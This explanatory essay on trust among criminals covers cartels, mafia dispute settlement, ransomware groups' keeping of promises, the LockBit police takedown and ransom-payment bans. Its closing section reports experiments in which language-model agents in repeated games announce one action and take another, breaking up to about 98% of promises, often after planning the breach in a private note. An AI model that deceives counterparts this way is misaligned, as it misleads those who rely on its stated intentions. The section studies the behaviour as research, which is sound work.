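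Brown and colleagues' explanation is that a gang with fewer rivals to fight can put more of its members to work collecting money. Another possible reason, from the theory of reputation, is that a gang that expects to hold a street for years has more to gain from regular customers than one that may lose it next month, though it also has more power to raise the price. The data can't separate these effects. They also come from a single large company with its own security staff, and a street vendor may have had a much worse experience.

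### When violence means that enforcement has failed

Drug traffickers can't sue over a bad shipment or an unpaid debt either, yet the economist Peter Reuter has argued that most drug markets are fairly peaceful, and that very violent ones, such as Mexico's, are exceptions that need explaining. His earlier book *Disorganized Crime* (1983) examined bookmaking, illegal lotteries and loan-sharking in New York. He found many small businesses, no organisation that controlled any of the three markets, and much less violence than people supposed, even by loan sharks. Those who fell out could take their dispute to a mafia member, whose reputation was usually enough to settle it. Reuter even suggested that the mafia might be relying on a reputation for violence that it no longer had the strength to back up.

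The economist Melissa Dell compared Mexican towns where the party behind the government's crackdown on traffickers had narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it had narrowly lost. Drug-related killings rose sharply after the narrow wins. Most of the evidence pointed to rival traffickers trying to take territory from groups that the crackdown had weakened. Like the killings in El Salvador before the pact, these deaths mainly show that the groups had no working agreement about who controlled what, so we can learn little from them about how traffickers treat a partner who doesn't pay.

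Criminals can also trust each other more if each knows of a violent crime the other committed. This is Schelling's remedy for the kidnapper and his prisoner, except that it binds both sides. Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013) describes a test of this idea by Paolo Campana and Federico Varese, who used Italian police wiretaps of a Camorra clan near Naples and a Russian mafia group in Rome. They found that members who had shared information about violent acts were more likely to cooperate, and that sharing such information predicted cooperation better than family ties did. But people may also confide in those they already trust, so the wiretaps don't prove that sharing secrets created the trust.

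### Which groups leave records

Police wiretap only groups they already suspect, and other records of criminal agreements are just as selective. Stigler warned in 1964 that accounts of cartels brought down by secret price-cutting were misleading, because cartels that avoid it are less likely to come to light. Many of the cartels that economists study are ones that prosecutors chose to pursue, and a member who feels cheated has a reason to talk to prosecutors. Relying on these cases could make cheating look like a bigger threat than it usually is.

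Historians' choice of cases may bias the evidence in the opposite direction, because a cartel that collapses in its first few months leaves few papers and makes a dull story. In Levenstein and Suslow's 19 industries, the average cartel lasted 14 years, well above the average in any of the larger samples, though the median was only six. The finding that cheating ended so few cartels comes from these industries, so it may apply only to cartels that had already controlled cheating well enough to be remembered.

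The Salvadoran distributor's accounts are less selective, because its staff recorded every payment as a routine business cost, whether or not anything went wrong. But they cover a company that could afford to pay and stayed in business throughout, so they leave out people such as a shopkeeper who refused to pay and fled the country.

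## Police files and leaked chats: do ransomware groups deliver after payment?

A ransomware group that locks a victim's files and steals copies offers to unlock the files and delete the copies in return for payment. If the earlier calculation about undetected breaches is right, the group may unlock the files but keep the copies, because victims can check only whether their files were unlocked.

### Paying for a key

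The best evidence on whether victims who pay get decryption keys comes from a study of 481 ransomware attacks by Meurs and colleagues. They used files from January 2019 to January 2023 held by the Dutch police and an incident response firm, a company that helps victims recover from attacks. They also collected 237 negotiation chats from 23 groups, but their figures on what happened after payment come only from the 119 victims in the case files who paid.

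| Problem after payment | Victims | Share of those who paid |
|---|---|---|
| No key | 3 | 2.5% |
| Key was late, partial or at first unusable | 8 | 6.7% |
| Attackers demanded more money | at least 9 | 7.6% |

In the three cases without a key, the attackers cut off contact as soon as they had the money. Other keys were faulty, and some unlocked only certain types of file. These cases are harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in badly written software rather than an intent to cheat. One service company paid about €300,000 after two hours of negotiation, waited two more days for a working key and lost nine days of business in all.

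In most of the further demands, the attackers exploited a vague agreement about what the first payment covered. One organisation paid €10,000, and the attackers then said this was the price per server and asked for about €1.3 million. The organisation refused and spent at least €2.5 million on recovery. A manufacturer paid €6,000 and then another €4,500, which unlocked everything. Nearly all these victims had no usable backups. By paying once, they had shown the attackers how badly they needed their files, some of which the attackers still held.

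None of the further demands concerned stolen data that the attackers had promised to delete, and no victim who paid suffered another attack within a year. Meurs and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly honour ransom agreements, as the reputation models predict.

With only 119 payers, the true rate of missing keys could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7% through chance alone. The files also leave out many victims. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that Dutch companies report about 40% of attacks to the police, and they expect the files to under-represent victims who broke the law by paying a group under sanctions. If the files covered 40% of all payers and 10% of the others never received a key, the true failure rate would be 7%, nearly three times the recorded rate. Meurs and colleagues call their figures likely lower bounds because victims don't always report what happened afterwards.

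The files can't show why attackers delivered, because the researchers had no systematic measure of each group's reputation. The files also predate the recent growth of groups that steal data without encrypting it.

### How attackers persuade victims

Before paying, victims have only the attackers' messages and their own advisers' experience to guide them. Hoevel (2025), in *Credibility Signals in Ransomware Negotiation Chats*, analysed 105 chats from five groups and identified six signals that attackers use to reduce victims' doubts. Two of these are unlocking a sample file and sending proof of the stolen data. Like a kidnapper's proof of life, they show only what the attackers can do.

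In *Preliminary Insights in the Language of Extortion in Ransomware Dialogues*, Cerutti, Giacomin and colleagues used a language model, with human checks, to label each message in a collection of real chats by its purpose. Attackers' attempts to project credibility or manage the relationship were most prominent in roughly the first 15% of a conversation. Arguments about fairness then dominated as the two sides haggled.

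Haggling itself may reassure victims. In the chats that Meurs and colleagues collected, no victim paid in conversations of ten messages or fewer, while about 45% paid in conversations of more than 50. After accounting for the number of messages, the researchers found no clear link between the size of the discount and payment. They suggest that a discount persuades victims because it makes the attackers look flexible and legitimate. But victims who intend to pay have more reason to keep talking, so willingness to pay may cause long conversations rather than result from them.

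The chats do not support Hernandez-Castro and colleagues' advice that criminals should set one price and never negotiate. LockBit's average discount was only about 8%, and about 7% of its victims paid. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of between 22% and 41%, and about a third of their victims paid. The groups differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of discounts.

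Professional advisers can compare a group's promises with its record. Ray Umerley, the security chief at Coveware, says in Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) that established groups leave a history of prices, leaks and working or faulty decryption keys. He adds that this history gives responders some basis for a forecast, though it doesn't make the groups trustworthy. Meurs and colleagues think incident response firms help enforce the reputation system in this way, much as the insurers at Lloyd's do for kidnapping. Advisers can't make this comparison when an attacker has no record. Individuals and small crews without an established name made up 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026.

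A good record does not guarantee reliable behaviour. In January 2020, Coveware was negotiating with attackers who used Dharma, a brand of ransomware with a fairly reliable history, when they disappeared for several weeks. The attackers later said a virus had made their whole team ill. Coveware thought this was a bad excuse until the pandemic spread, and now thinks they may have been among the first people to catch COVID-19.

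### Paying for deletion

Coveware was already warning in 2020 that ransomware groups were breaking their promises about stolen data. Dissent (2020) reproduced Coveware's list of offenders in *Don't pay ransom on the promise your data will be deleted*. The group behind Sodinokibi (REvil) returned to victims weeks after they had paid and threatened to publish the same data. Netwalker and Mespinoza published the data of companies that had paid to keep it private. Conti showed victims fake files as proof of deletion.

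Meurs and colleagues found no repeated demands over undeleted data, although they studied the period these cases date from. Coveware didn't say how many of its clients faced such demands, so they may have been too rare to appear among 119 Dutch payers. Or most of the Dutch payers may have wanted a key, and some may never have learned what happened to their data.

Dissent, who runs a website about data breaches, regretted that Coveware and other experts hadn't publicly named each group as soon as it broke its word. An adviser who keeps a client's bad experience confidential protects the group's reputation as well as the client's. Naming offenders also has limits. Victims paid in about a third of the REvil and Conti chats that Meurs and colleagues collected, although some of those payments may have come before the warning.

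Victims may still want to pay for a promise to delete stolen data even when they know such promises are unreliable. The Silent Ransom Group, a gang based in Russia, steals files from American law firms without locking them, sometimes by sending impostors into the firms' offices. In October 2026 an unidentified person published thousands of the group's internal messages. According to *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* (Martin, 2026), one firm told the group that its executives had authorised $1 million. The firm wanted proof that the group would destroy every copy, and pointed out that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete. Another victim first offered $100,000, which a gang member mocked as "missing a zero", and eventually agreed to $6 million.

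Silent Ransom Group's leaked records list about $200 million in settlements. Paganini (2026), in *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*, puts the total at $207 million from 27 law firms over six months, an average of nearly $8 million each. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, linked addresses in the leak to known extortions by the group but couldn't confirm all the claims in it.

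A law firm with enough at stake can sensibly pay criminals it doesn't trust, just as a hostage's family can. Coveware advises against paying but accepts that payment may reduce the risk of a leak in the short or medium term.

Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the leaked chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their incident private. The gang may have intended to keep its word, but it kept records of who had paid and couldn't keep them secret.

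### When several criminals hold the same data

A ransom payment can fail when the criminal who takes the money isn't the only one with the files. In 2024, criminals stole the health data of about 192 million people from Change Healthcare, an American company that handles medical data. According to Paubox (2026), an email security firm, the company paid a reported $22 million to the gang that ran the ransomware. The gang then vanished without giving a share to the affiliate who had carried out the attack. The affiliate still had the data and began its own negotiation. Paubox reports that the company ended up paying the affiliate as well.

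The gang cheated its affiliate, as the theory predicts for a group about to abandon its name. It had also taken Change Healthcare's ransom in return for a promise it couldn't keep without the affiliate's cooperation. The affiliate had received nothing from that ransom, so it had a strong reason to demand another.

Customers of Klue, a market intelligence provider, could have lost out even if the criminals who stole their data had dealt honestly with Klue and deleted every copy they had. In June 2026, a new group called Icarus stole sales records that Klue held for its customers. Klue reportedly paid. According to Coveware by Veeam, Klue told customers on 24 June that Icarus had said it was taking steps to delete the data. Reports then emerged that someone had broken into Icarus itself. Another group, which had promised the customers nothing, posted what appeared to be some of their data and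 demanded a ransom.

A promise to delete stolen data becomes less reliable with each extra person who holds a copy. If one criminal has a 90% chance of keeping the data private, the chance that three acting independently all do so is only 73%. Their incentives may also be worse, because outsiders can't easily tell which of them leaked the data. An affiliate who secretly sells a copy keeps all the money, while most of the damage falls on the reputation of the group named on the ransom note.

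### Fewer victims pay

Coveware's payment rate covers all kinds of cyber extortion it handles, and averaged about 30% over the four quarters of 2024. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) put it at 23% for the third quarter of 2025, then a record low. It fell to another low of 19% in the second quarter of 2026, when 15% of clients who faced only a threat to publish stolen data paid. Both rates rose slightly the next quarter, when nearly 80% of cases ended without a payment.

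These percentages rest on few cases. The breakdowns by industry and company size for the second quarter of 2026 suggest a total of about 99 clients, of whom about 19 would have paid. Chance could move such a rate by about eight percentage points in either direction. The payment rate for data theft alone comes from an even smaller group. In the last quarter of 2025 it was about 25%, compared with 20% overall, according to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite*, so clients that quarter were more willing to pay for a promise about stolen data, which they couldn't check, than for a decryption key.

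Coveware also has a commercial interest in what it reports. It sells help with extortion, and its owner, Veeam, sells backup software. Coveware advises clients to start by assuming they won't pay, so a low payment rate partly reflects its own advice. The company acknowledges that its cases aren't a representative sample.

Other counts are similar. At GuidePoint, another firm that negotiates for victims, the share of clients who paid fell in a year from 50% to just under 21% (about six of 29), according to Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, cites a Chainalysis estimate that about 28% of victims paid in 2025 and a Verizon report in which 69% refused.

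The clearest decline in payment rates is across five mass thefts by one group, Cl0p. Each time, it exploited a flaw in software that many organisations used to transfer or store data, stole the data and threatened to publish it. The rates are Coveware's estimates.

| Year | Software | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Accellion | more than 100 | about 25% |
| 2023 | GoAnywhere | 100–150 | about 20% |
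| 2023 | MOVEit | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% |
| 2024 | Cleo | several hundred | none among Coveware's cases |
| 2025 | Oracle E-Business Suite | no figure given | among the lowest of the five |

Although the share of victims who paid fell, the number who paid rose. On these estimates, 20 to 30 organisations paid after the GoAnywhere theft and 50 to 75 after MOVEit. A group that can rob thousands of victims at once can keep operating even if very few of them trust it, at least until almost nobody pays.

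### Why some surveys find much higher figures

*The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos of 2,158 organisations that had suffered an attack, found that 48% of those whose data the attackers had encrypted paid. Attackers encrypted data in only 56% of attacks, so about 27 of every 100 organisations attacked had their data encrypted and paid. Adding any that paid over stolen data alone would raise that figure somewhat. Coveware's rate includes many cases in which attackers encrypted nothing, so it should be lower than Sophos's 48%.

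Surveys also find much higher rates of re-extortion than the Dutch files, in which Meurs and colleagues found a rate of 7.6%. Proofpoint (2026), a company that sells email security, surveyed 953 security professionals in 12 countries and found that 37% of payers had faced additional demands. Paubox, citing the news site TechCrunch, reported this figure as more than a third.

The two studies agree more closely about keys. TechRadar's *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back* reports Proofpoint's finding that 2% of victims paid and never regained access, close to the 2.5% of Dutch payers who never received a key. The studies differ on further demands, and some of that gap could reflect a real change, since the Dutch files end in January 2023 and stolen data give criminals a reason to come back. Respondents may also have counted a separate charge for deletion,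 or a demand from a different criminal, as a second ransom.

But the survey's payment figures give reason for caution. IT Brew reports that 93% of affected American organisations in it said they had paid. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026* (2026), 56% had paid and got their data back. Sophos' figure excludes victims who paid but didn't get their data back. If there are few of these, they can't account for much of the gap, so the two companies probably surveyed very different kinds of victim.

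CrowdStrike's *State of Ransomware Survey* (2025), which polled 1,100 security leaders, found an even higher figure, with 83% of organisations that paid being "attacked again". This needn't mean that the same criminals returned or that anyone broke a promise. In the same survey, 78% of all organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year. With attacks that common, most victims would expect another whether or not they had paid.

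### Distrust, backups and the law

A victim that can restore its files doesn't need a decryption key, however reliable the seller. In the Dutch files, victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay, while partial backups made no measurable difference to payment. This pattern is consistent with backups replacing the key, though firms with good backups may also be better prepared in other ways.

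Better backups have had less effect on payment in Sophos's survey. Among victims whose data was encrypted, the share who recovered it from backups rose from 54% to 66% in a year, but 48% still paid, close to the four-year average of 50%. These shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of victims both used backups and paid. Some may have needed a key for files that the backups missed, and others may have paid to keep stolen data private.

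Cl0p stole data without locking anything, so backups can't explain why its victims stopped paying. Coveware thinks many MOVEit victims refused because they could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken, and that the Cleo data weren't very sensitive. Neither explanation fits the Oracle theft, in which the data were often sensitive and victims often couldn't tell what Cl0p had taken. Conditions were similar in 2021, when about a quarter of victims paid, but hardly anyone paid after the Oracle theft in 2025.

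Coveware's explanation is that victims had learned how little they get for paying. Part of this is distrust, after years of groups keeping, leaking or reselling data. But even if every group kept its word, a company that paid would still have to notify regulators and the people whose data the criminals took, and those people could still sue. A promise to delete the data is therefore worth less to the victim, however credible it is, and Coveware's payment rates don't distinguish this effect from distrust.

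The law firms in the Silent Ransom Group's leaked records suggest that a victim's willingness to pay depends a great deal on the value of silence. These firms had as much reason as Cl0p's victims to distrust criminals, and at least one cited LockBit's broken promises while offering $1 million. But a firm that might keep a breach secret gains more from paying than a company whose customers will hear about it anyway. Several organisations named in the records have never acknowledged an incident.

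Coveware expects some groups to respond by going back to locking files, because returns from data theft have become less predictable. Victims who pay to have files unlocked can check whether the group kept its promise. In Sophos's survey, the share of attacks that encrypted data had already risen from 50% to 56% in a year.

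## Police operations and payment bans: what happens when trust is attacked

If a good reputation persuades victims to pay, destroying a ransomware group's reputation should cut its income, even if it can still break into networks. Police from Britain, the United States and other countries tried this on LockBit in February 2024. They took over its systems and used its own website to publish evidence that it had lied. Governments have also attacked the trade by refusing to pay ransoms or forbidding others to pay them. These cases are natural experiments, in which events outside the researchers' control change the conditions they want to study, but several conditions usually change at once.

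### How LockBit built its name

A group that leases out ransomware has to win the trust of affiliates as well as victims. Most groups collect the ransom themselves and pass on the affiliate's share, usually 80%, so they can vanish with all of it, as the gang in the Change Healthcare case did. LockBit first appeared in September 2019 under the name ABCD and began advertising on Russian crime forums as LockBit in January 2020. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* (Gray, Manatova and colleagues, 2025) reports that LockBit let affiliates collect the ransom and send it 20% afterwards. To make sure they paid, its administrator released the decryption tool only once the commission had arrived.

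The administrator, who used the name LockBitSupp, also sought publicity by giving interviews and paying people $1,000 to get the LockBit logo tattooed. *Inside ransomware groups* (Phipps and Nurse, 2026) reports that LockBit ran technical writing contests and paid people who found flaws in its software. When an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised, gave the hospital a free decryption tool and said it had expelled the attacker. By 2023–2024, LockBit was responsible for about a quarter of all ransomware attacks, according to Britain's National Crime Agency in *Operation Cronos*.

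Victims learned about LockBit largely through other people. In *The Ransomware Trust Paradox*, a 2024 conference talk, the security researcher Max Smeets argued that ransomware groups rely on journalists and security companies to spread the reputation they need. Most hackers try to stay hidden, but these groups want future victims to read about them and conclude that they deliver what they sell. Computer Weekly's *How ransomware gangs use the tech media against their victims* describes gangs courting reporters to pressure victims and attract affiliates. Smeets called for a code of ethics for reporting on ransomware.

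Press coverage can hurt a group as well as help it. A story about a firm that paid and still lost its data makes the group's assurances less credible. Coverage probably matters most to victims who negotiate alone, because professional negotiators keep their own records.

### What police seized and published

On the evening of 19 February 2024, LockBit's websites stopped working. An hour later they returned with a notice that the National Crime Agency controlled them. The agency had led an international operation called Cronos. According to its *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group*, police had taken the system that affiliates used to run their attacks, the leak site, the ransomware's source code and more than 1,000 decryption keys. They had also arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine and frozen over 200 cryptocurrency accounts.

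Police kept the leak site up with its original design, but replaced the victims with press releases, indictments and details of LockBit's own operations, some behind the countdown timers that LockBit had used to threaten victims. *Unveiling the Fallout*, an account of the following weeks by the security company Trend Micro, reports that affiliates who logged in found a personal message telling them that police might be in touch. Police also hinted that LockBitSupp had been talking to them. Within an hour, people on Telegram were spreading rumours that he was an informer.

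For victims, the most important disclosure was that LockBit's servers still held data belonging to some who had paid. In May the agency said in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* that LockBit did not routinely delete data after payment. The agency did not say how many paying victims' data it had found, so nobody can calculate from its statements how often LockBit broke its word. It had also found many cases where the decryption tool failed and neither LockBit nor the affiliate helped. The affiliate who attacked the children's hospital had never left LockBit, and he went on to build 127 more attacks and received several ransoms.

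The same announcement named LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national. Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him, and the US offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Khoroshev had once offered the same sum to anyone who could discover his identity.

### Did fewer victims pay afterwards?

LockBit launched a new version, LockBit 4.0, in December 2024. An unknown hacker broke into the website its affiliates used and leaked the database, which covers 132 days up to late April 2025. Gray and colleagues compared the leaked data with the National Crime Agency's figures for the period before the operation. They report that the share of attacks that led to payment fell from 54% to 11.5%.

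These two percentages don't measure the same thing. The agency identified 194 affiliates, of whom 148 had built attacks and 119 had negotiated with victims. Of those 119, 39 had apparently never received a ransom, which leaves 80 who had. The 54% is 80 divided by 148, so it is the share of affiliates who had built attacks that were paid at least once. Gray and colleagues treat the 148 as attacks and the 80 as paying victims, but the agency counted over 7,000 attacks built in that period. The agency says at least 2,110 victims negotiated and gives no figure for how many paid.

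The 11.5% figure is 18 payments divided by 156 versions of the ransomware that affiliates had prepared for particular companies. The leaked database can also be used to count affiliates.

| | LockBit 3.0, June 2022 to February 2024 | LockBit 4.0, December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates who built attacks | 148 | 54 |
| Affiliates paid at least once | 80 | 10 |
| Share of these affiliates ever paid | 54% | 18.5% |
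| Attacks aimed at particular companies | not published | 156 |
| Payments by victims | not published | 18 |
| Payments per attack | unknown | 11.5% |

Counted this way, the rate fell about threefold. Even that comparison is biased against LockBit 4.0, because its affiliates had only four months to get paid, while the earlier ones had up to 20. If an affiliate's chance of receiving a first ransom were the same every month, a 54% success rate within 20 months would imply only about 15% within the first four, slightly below the observed 18.5%. That assumption is crude, since skilled affiliates probably get paid quickly and others never do. Still, the figures for affiliates are too weak to show that victims became less willing to pay.

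Comparing victims would be better, but the available comparison is no more conclusive. Of the 118 LockBit 4.0 victims that Gray and colleagues could confirm, 18 paid, or 15%. In the earlier negotiation chats that Meurs and colleagues collected, about 7% of LockBit's victims had paid. That figure may be too low, because the chats LockBit made public often came from failed negotiations.

The ransom payments are stronger evidence that LockBit had declined. Gray and colleagues traced about $2.46 million in ransoms on the blockchain, the public record of cryptocurrency transactions. One payment of $2.1 million made up 86% of this, and the other 17 averaged about $20,000. Payments to a wider set of LockBit addresses also fell sharply after the operation. Computer Weekly reports that Smeets counted only eight payments to LockBit 4.0, but ITPro's *LockBit data dump reveals a treasure trove of intel*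 reports that the security firm Trellix also found 18, worth about $2.3 million.

Smeets attributes the decline to LockBit's ruined name. Several other changes could have produced it:

- LockBit 4.0 let in anyone who paid $777, although some affiliates may have joined without paying. Earlier affiliates had paid thousands. Weaker criminals would attack smaller firms and collect less, whatever victims thought of LockBit.
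- Arrests and the exposure of affiliates' usernames gave skilled criminals a reason to leave. By May 2024 the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69.
- Sanctions on Khoroshev made it legally risky to pay LockBit.
- Victims were becoming less willing to pay ransomware groups in general, as Coveware's figures show.
- LockBitSupp was already in trouble with other criminals. Two leading crime forums, Exploit and XSS, had banned him shortly before the operation, and someone who sold access to hacked networks had publicly accused him of not paying.

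Some of these are also effects of a lost reputation. Gray and colleagues suggest that LockBit may have let anyone join for $777 because better affiliates no longer trusted it. If so, the police did most of their damage by destroying criminals' trust in LockBit, and victims' distrust may have played only a small part.

### What the leak site showed

Researchers in Delft and Yokohama had been recording LockBit's leak site every six hours since June 2023. Their paper, *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0’s Extortion Lifecycle* (Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,856 listed victims over 532 days. They saw 981 of them while the countdown to publication was still running. LockBit eventually published data from 853 of these victims and removed the other 128 listings before the countdown ended. Of those 128 listings, 45 disappeared immediately after the police operation. The remaining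 83 victims, or 8.5% of the 981, may have paid, though the researchers couldn't observe payments.

Before the operation, LockBit often removed victims more than ten days before their deadlines. Afterwards, nearly all removals came in the last five days. Pa Pa and colleagues infer that victims had begun to doubt LockBit's threats and were waiting to see what would happen.

Trend Micro noticed the same late removals and suspected LockBit of listing companies it had never attacked. LockBit would have to remove those names before the countdown ended because it had no data to publish, and to an outsider this would look like a last-minute payment. LockBit was certainly padding its site. Of the 95 victims it posted in the first weeks after the operation, over two-thirds had been attacked before it, and others had recently appeared on rival groups' sites. The change in timing could therefore come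 from hesitant victims, invented ones or both.

The site also shows how well the group recovered. LockBit was back online within five days, and in May 2024, three days after the authorities named Khoroshev, it posted a surge of victims, both new and old. New listings declined sharply only after police announced four more arrests in October. This pattern is easier to explain by the group losing people than by victims losing trust in it, because lost trust should have reduced payments but not necessarily attacks.

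LockBit has continued operating after several announcements of its decline. *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes it as repeatedly reviving despite police action, and Harper (2026), in *Inside LockBit 5.0*, found from leaked screenshots that the group had kept most of its infrastructure and procedures. LockBit also kept its name, which was unusual. Conti and BlackCat, the other groups that Phipps and Nurse studied, gave up theirs after serious setbacks. If LockBit had done the same, it would have lost whatever value the name still had to affiliates.

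### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

Attacking a group's reputation makes victims less willing to pay. Governments that refuse all concessions also aim to reduce payments, usually arguing that each ransom encourages the next kidnapping. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested this argument in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*. They sorted countries into three groups by how often they gave in to terrorists. Using a statistical model, they estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiations led to 64–87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26–57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

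One objection is that a third factor may drive both concessions and kidnappings. When a terrorist group gains territory, it can take more hostages and hold them more securely, which helps it win concessions. Kidnappings would then rise after successful negotiations even if the ransoms did not encourage more of them. Governments also hide many of the ransoms they pay, so any count of concessions is incomplete.

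Another objection comes from comparing hostages' nationalities. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, 2017), a study for the think tank New America, found that terrorists did not kidnap citizens of paying countries disproportionately often. But jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union, where several governments were willing to pay, and only 25% of their American hostages. On these figures, the American policy of refusing concessions led to hostages' deaths without making other Americans safer.

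The two studies are compatible if kidnappers seize any Westerner they can find and learn the nationality later. A French ransom then encourages the kidnapping of Americans as much as that of French citizens, and an American refusal protects both about equally. Comparing nationalities can't detect an effect that all of them share. The comparison does show that a country refusing alone bears all the harm of its policy while others receive much of the benefit. A single firm that refuses to pay a ransomware group is in the same position.

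### Forbidding payment

A law against paying could solve this problem by making everyone refuse together. It could also make refusal more believable, since a victim who has vowed not to pay can change her mind after an attack but can't repeal a statute. It is hard to tell from the known cases how well this works, because governments have passed such laws alongside other measures or failed to enforce them.

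Italy adopted the best-known ban in 1991, after two decades of kidnappings by bandits and mafia groups. The law required prosecutors to freeze the assets of the victim and close relatives, and outlawed kidnap insurance. Kidnapping then almost died out, but it had already fallen far from its peak in the late 1970s. The same law also offered protection to criminals who testified against their associates, which may have frightened kidnappers more than the asset freeze did. Families had a strong motive to borrow secretly and hide the kidnapping from the police, so official figures may exaggerate the decline.

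Under a 2022 Nigerian law, anyone who pays a ransom faces at least 15 years in prison. Most affected families still pay, and nobody has gone to prison for paying, so Nigeria's experience is weak evidence of what an enforced ban would do.

Ransomware may suit a ban better, because organisations keep accounts and a public body would struggle to hide a large payment. In July 2025 the British government announced that it would ban ransomware payments by operators of critical infrastructure and by public bodies, including schools, local councils and the National Health Service. The plan, which required new legislation, would also make other businesses tell the authorities before they paid. British councils would be required to do what Berlin's government did by choice when it refused to pay Rhysida.

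Such a ban deters attacks only if criminals expect nearly everyone to obey it. In the earlier example, a failed attack cost the criminal 1 and a successful one brought in 40. With those figures, attacking schools remains profitable if more than about one school in 40 pays secretly. A ban may still divert criminals who have better options, but they will then attack private firms that can legally pay. Criminals who can sell stolen data have a reason to keep attacking schools even if no school pays.

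American sanctions work like a ban on paying one particular group, but the group can get around them by changing the name of its ransomware. In 2019 the US imposed sanctions on Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime group, which made it effectively illegal for American organisations to pay it. According to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*, the group replaced its ransomware, BitPaymer, with WastedLocker in 2020 and then used three more names between December 2020 and about March 2021, probably so that victims wouldn't realise whom they were paying. Changing names so often also meant that the group couldn't build a record that future victims could check.

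### Who pays for the loss of trust

Paying can be much cheaper for a victim than refusing. Suppose a firm would lose 100 without its files, the ransom is 40, and the group delivers a working key 95% of the time. A firm that pays loses 45 on average. If the police persuade every victim that the group can't be trusted, each refuses and loses 100. Victims as a whole are then better off only if attacks fall by more than 55%. The National Crime Agency reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73% after the operation, but some affiliates may have continued under other names.

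Smeets has found a possible reason for current victims to refuse to pay. Using data that police seized, he compared press coverage of 100 companies that paid LockBit with coverage of 100 that didn't, and found that the payers were more likely to appear in the news. Payment may not be the cause, since companies with worse disruption are both more likely to pay and more newsworthy. A writer who had heard Smeets present the work disagreed with him on WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, arguing that refusing can cost a company several times as much as paying, and that buying the decryption key may be the quickest way to restore its business.

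Police can reduce this harm by giving victims the decryption keys they would otherwise have to buy. By May 2024 the Cronos partners held more than 2,500 of LockBit's keys, and the National Crime Agency had contacted nearly 240 British victims to offer help. Police couldn't do the same for stolen data, because seizing one copy doesn't delete the criminals' other copies. Pa Pa and colleagues found that the operation may have left six victims worse off. LockBit had been offering to sell or destroy their data for between about $60,000 and $5 million. After the takedown it listed the victims again without a price, and probably published their data for free.

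The harm from distrust also depends on whether the group would have kept its promise. A firm that wrongly believes a group won't send a working key may lose files it could have recovered. A firm that learned from the police that LockBit kept stolen data lost much less, because LockBit was unlikely to delete the data even if paid.

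## Experiments: do AI agents keep promises and respond to reputation?

Police ruined LockBit's reputation only once, and several other things were changing at the time, so the effect of losing that reputation is hard to isolate. With AI agents, researchers can run the same game many times and change one condition at a time. They can also have an agent write down its intentions before it makes a promise, which they can't do with kidnappers. But a language model generates that private plan like any other text, so the plan may not reflect what led to the decision.

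### Promises among the same five players

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents play a ten-round game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, told the others what it would do, and then chose its action. The announcements were free and non-binding. Afterwards, every agent saw what all five had announced, done and earned. Each agent then gave the others trust scores from 1 to 5 and saw those scores before the next round.

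The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in six games. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all are better off if everyone orders the cheap one. Twenty groups played each game with each model, which gave every model 1,000 chances per game to break its word.

| Model | A game with few broken promises | A game with many |
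|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link, 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma, 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link, 0% | Volunteer's Dilemma, 61.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons, 10.2% | El Farol Bar, 98.6% |

In the Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so an agent gains little by promising more than it will give. The differences between games are so large that no single figure describes how honest a model is.

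Most breaches were already in the agent's private plan, including over 90% in the settings where agents broke the most promises. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game in which one player must make a sacrifice or all of them lose. Only 4.5% of its breaches there were planned, because it usually announced the action it had planned and then took a different one.

The prompts may have encouraged lying. Shi and colleagues told each agent to maximise its outcome, and asked it separately what it would do and what it would say. They warn against treating their rates as estimates for agents in ordinary use.

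Agents sometimes helped the others by breaking a promise. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4% of their promises and earned 2.99 each, just short of the 3 they would have earned if all had cooperated. The GPT-5.2 agents usually announced the cheap meal, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.

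Some agents changed their behaviour after being caught. Every Claude agent broke its promise in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2 agents broke at least 90% of their promises in all ten rounds and gave each other almost the lowest possible trust scores. Since none of them believed the promises, lying gained them nothing, and an agent that ordered the cheap meal would only have helped pay for the others' expensive ones.

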